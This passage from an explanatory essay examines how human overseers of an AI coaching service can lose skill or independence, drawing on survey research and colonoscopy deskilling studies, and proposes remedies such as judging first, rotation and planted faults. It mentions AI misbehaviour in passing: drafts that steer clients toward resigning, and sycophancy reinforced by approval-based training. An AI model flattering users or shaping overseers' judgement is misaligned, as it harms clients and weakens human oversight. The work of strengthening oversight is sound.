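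- **Does the measure of success fit the clients' aims?** Handing in one's notice counts towards the company's target for clients who have "taken action". Counting the clients who stay would be no better, because some of them would be right to leave.
- **Should the service use AI for this at all?** The AI could help the employee list her options and leave the decision for a conversation with a human coach. The reviewer might even conclude that nobody who works for the employer should advise on leaving it.

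The last two questions can lead to double-loop learning because they challenge the service's goals as well as its methods. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish reviewing decisions, where a person asks whether each was acceptable, from setting rules in advance, where a person asks whether the rules adequately limit what the system may decide.

People seem to think of critical thinking mainly as checking answers. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) about using AI. Of these, 125 described checking its output against clear criteria, 114 compared it with outside sources, and 77 applied more subjective standards. One, who worked in social care, considered whether the AI's suggestions were realistic, since not every care company has the money or equipment to follow them. Only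 six described working out their goals before using the AI. The survey asked about people's own tasks, so they had little reason to mention the design of a service. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a good approver will ask the process reviewer's questions without being told to.

### Judgement formed separately or through the AI

An overseer also has to be able to answer these questions without relying on the AI. Baum and Laux distinguish "complementary" arrangements, in which a person's judgement stays separate from the system, from "hybrid" ones, in which the system partly shapes how she perceives or reasons. Their test is whether she could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score but also weighs the law and her own impressions could have done so, whereas a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through AI images laid over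 the patient's body could not.

Hybrid judgement can be an advantage, since the surgeon may operate better with the images. It becomes a problem when the same person, whether in the loop or on it, has to check the system, because oversight requires judgement that is at least partly independent of the system. Baum and Laux add that the system can influence an overseer even when she overrides it, since she may still be using its framing of the problem.

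Suppose the approval screen shows an AI summary above the draft: "Client is ready to leave and needs practical support." The resignation plan fits this summary because the AI wrote both. A coach who reads the employee's own message first is more likely to notice the remark about winter. The Friday reviewer can have the same problem if the AI sorts conversations by subject. If it files this one under "career change", she won't find it when she searches for conflicts with managers.

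Baum and Laux consider independence a matter of degree, and how to measure it is still an open question. The company could give its reviewers 20 conversations without the AI's replies or labels and compare their judgements with those of coaches who have never used the AI. If the reviewers' judgements were closer than the coaches' to the AI's usual answers, the reviewers might have lost some independence, but they might also have learned something useful from the AI. A third group of experts would have to judge which answers were better.

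### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One of them, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, is that automation takes over routine tasks and leaves the exceptions to people, who then lack the everyday practice that would prepare them.

In the coaching service, the AI handles ordinary quarrels and passes threats, harassment and hints of suicide to human coaches. Before the company introduced the AI, a coach might have heard 50 ordinary quarrels for every case of bullying, and learned from them how bullying sounds different. Now she gets the hardest conversations without that practice, and a coach who joins afterwards may never get that practice. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people who learn a new task with AI may never develop the skills they would need to check it.

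Baum and Laux argue that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop changes the mental demands on her and may make effective oversight harder, because she has to stay alert to a process in which she takes no part. The approver in the coaching service judges a reply every minute, though she gets little practice in thinking of a better one herself. The log reader has more time to think but may go weeks without talking to a client.

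### What workers report about their own thinking

Bainbridge explains why overseers might lose skill but not how much they lose. The survey by Lee and colleagues offers indirect evidence. They recruited people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and asked each to describe three tasks. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically. They rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

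In the survey, people reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves or in their ability to evaluate its output. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) points out that their general trust in AI was not a significant predictor. If overseers are similar, a coach's view of how good the AI is at career advice matters more than her scepticism of AI in general. The physicians in the heart-sound trial lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI, and in the survey, low self-confidence and high confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking.

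The survey cannot show that AI weakens anyone's thinking, because it relied on what people said about themselves at one point in time. Confident people may simply give themselves more credit for thinking critically. Checking a reliable tool less can also be sensible. Lee and colleagues themselves note that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have thought hard before deciding not to change it. Researchers are still testing which features of AI affect critical thinking, according to *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025).

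People also said they spent less effort on producing material and more on checking facts, fitting the AI's answers into their work and keeping the task on course. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that AI seems to redistribute critical thinking instead of removing it. But Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that checking keeps the same skills in practice as doing the work.

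Microsoft Research, where most of the survey team works, adds that people may check AI output less critically when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. This is reasonable as long as people can recognise high stakes. A coach would probably check a plan to resign closely but might not check time-management tips as carefully, so she could miss the problem with the AI's reply to the bullied man.

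### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Studies of colonoscopy measure skill more directly. An endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancerous, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 procedures.

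Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no control group of endoscopists who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends as other possible explanations for the drop, which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The endoscopists still found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 procedures, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

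In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the endoscopists may have reallocated their skills. With an AI watching for growths, they could concentrate on inspecting the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths mattered. The letter writers argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or misleading. But using those abilities is an overseer's job. In their reply to this letter and other critics, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

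A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures in three phases. The table gives the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
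|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while they used it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Three of the six experienced endoscopists got worse and the other three got better.

The studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. Their trial may also have missed a real loss. The less experienced endoscopists had almost a year and a half more practice by the last phase, and three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in that phase. For the experienced group, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding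 a growth to a 12% rise.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study "a reassuring signal", but people may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

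Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from sensing that an employee is frightened, so we can learn little about coaches from the percentages. But the company's coaches, like the Polish endoscopists, would keep using the AI. The Polish researchers also give a warning that applies to any such service. If using AI weakens people's unaided work, comparing their work with and without it will make the AI look better than it is. Before introducing the AI, the company should therefore test how well its coaches judge conversations, and it should repeat the test every year.

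### How careless approvals could train a worse AI

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an AI have fewer occasions to look for evidence themselves, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Their skills then fade, and they approve more than they should.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train the AI on those approvals. Suppose the coaching company's provider treats every approved reply as a good example. If the coach is tired and approves 30 confident plans in an afternoon, the provider will train the AI to write more of them. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings probably made ChatGPT's flattery worse in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues would allow such training only if someone checks approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight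 is. Otherwise, careless case review could undo the process reviewer's repairs.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results of a search engine but authorise the actions of an agent, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. This reply is weaker for a coach, who evaluates text much as she would search results. The Norwegian trial also suggests that lasting decline is not inevitable. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of it concerns people who supervise an agent while using it for their own work.

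Their advice to organisations is more persuasive. They recommend combining several supports, since no single one is likely to be enough. The table applies the main supports to the coaching service.

| Remedy | What a coach would do | Which review it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Write down the client's main problem and biggest risk before opening the AI's draft | Both; a log reader can do the same before she reads the AI's reply |
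| Reasoning prompts | Answer "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before approving a serious plan | Mainly case review |
| Training | Study the AI's known faults and practise recognising them | Both |
| Unaided work | Regularly coach some clients without AI | Both |
| Breaks and rotation | Stop after a set time, or switch between reviewing and coaching | Mainly case review, though new readers may also see different patterns in the logs |
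| Planted faults | Review work that contains known errors | Both, but each needs a different test |

### What is known about the remedies

Researchers have tested ways of making people think before they rely on an AI, with conflicting results. According to Lee and colleagues, Buçinca and her co-authors found that such measures, such as making people wait for the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that explanations alone do not solve overreliance. But in the heart-sound trial, physicians who had to make their own judgment first did no better when the AI failed.

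Judging first also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Thirty seconds of notes on each of 2,000 replies would add almost 17 hours a week. Notes on only the 150 replies about conflicts with managers would take 75 minutes. The notes are useful even when the coach later changes her mind. If a second coach, judging blind, usually preferred them to her final decisions, the company would know that the AI's drafts were making her decisions worse. Baum and Laux similarly recommend showing people where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

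Green concluded in 2021 that training had not reliably stopped people from accepting bad advice. Mitchell and colleagues propose teaching overseers what kinds of error to expect and how to notice when their own attention is slipping, but they give no results. In the survey, confidence in the AI on a given task predicted critical thinking but general trust did not, which is some reason to make training specific to the task. The company could show coaches ten old drafts in which the AI told people how to resign when they had asked whether they should. Process reviewers would need other exercises, such as working out who is missing from a sample. Neither kind of training prepares people well for a fault nobody has seen before.

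Regular unaided work is the obvious answer to the problem Bainbridge described, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it too, but the Polish study gives a reason for caution. After the AI was introduced, 648 of the 1,382 procedures it counted (47%) were done without AI, yet detection in those procedures was lower than before. The study did not test unaided work as a remedy, because it did not compare endoscopists who did more of it with those who did less. It does suggest that an occasional afternoon without AI may not be enough. A coach who sees her own clients every week would at least hear how they react to advice, which she can't learn from approving drafts or reading logs.

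Some indirect evidence supports breaks and rotation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference poster, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Repeated alerts may have tired the endoscopists and erased the AI's benefit by the fourth procedure, but the study did not test whether a break would restore it.

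In the coaching service, an approver could review for an hour and then coach for an hour. Rotation might also relieve log readers of the boredom that the university tutors described, but a coach who reads logs for only one week in eight could miss a fault that builds up slowly. Having two readers with overlapping terms would avoid this but take more staff time.

Planted faults can measure whether reviewers are paying attention, but this does not show that they keep reviewers attentive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault should trigger a break, a change of task or more training. The company could test this by giving half of its approvers one of these whenever they miss a fault, then comparing the two groups' catch rates after three months. To test a process reviewer, the company would need to plant a recurring fault in the sample she reads, such as six invented conversations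 in which the AI tells people how to resign when they asked whether they should. It could then check whether she recognises the pattern and finds the instruction behind it.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted faults and audits do not depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment, so they can still help when she is too tired to notice that she is tired. They also want employers to stop rewarding overseers for volume. The coaching company would have to make that change first, because asking all three questions about the resignation plan could easily take five minutes, and a coach with 2,000 replies to approve has one minute for each.
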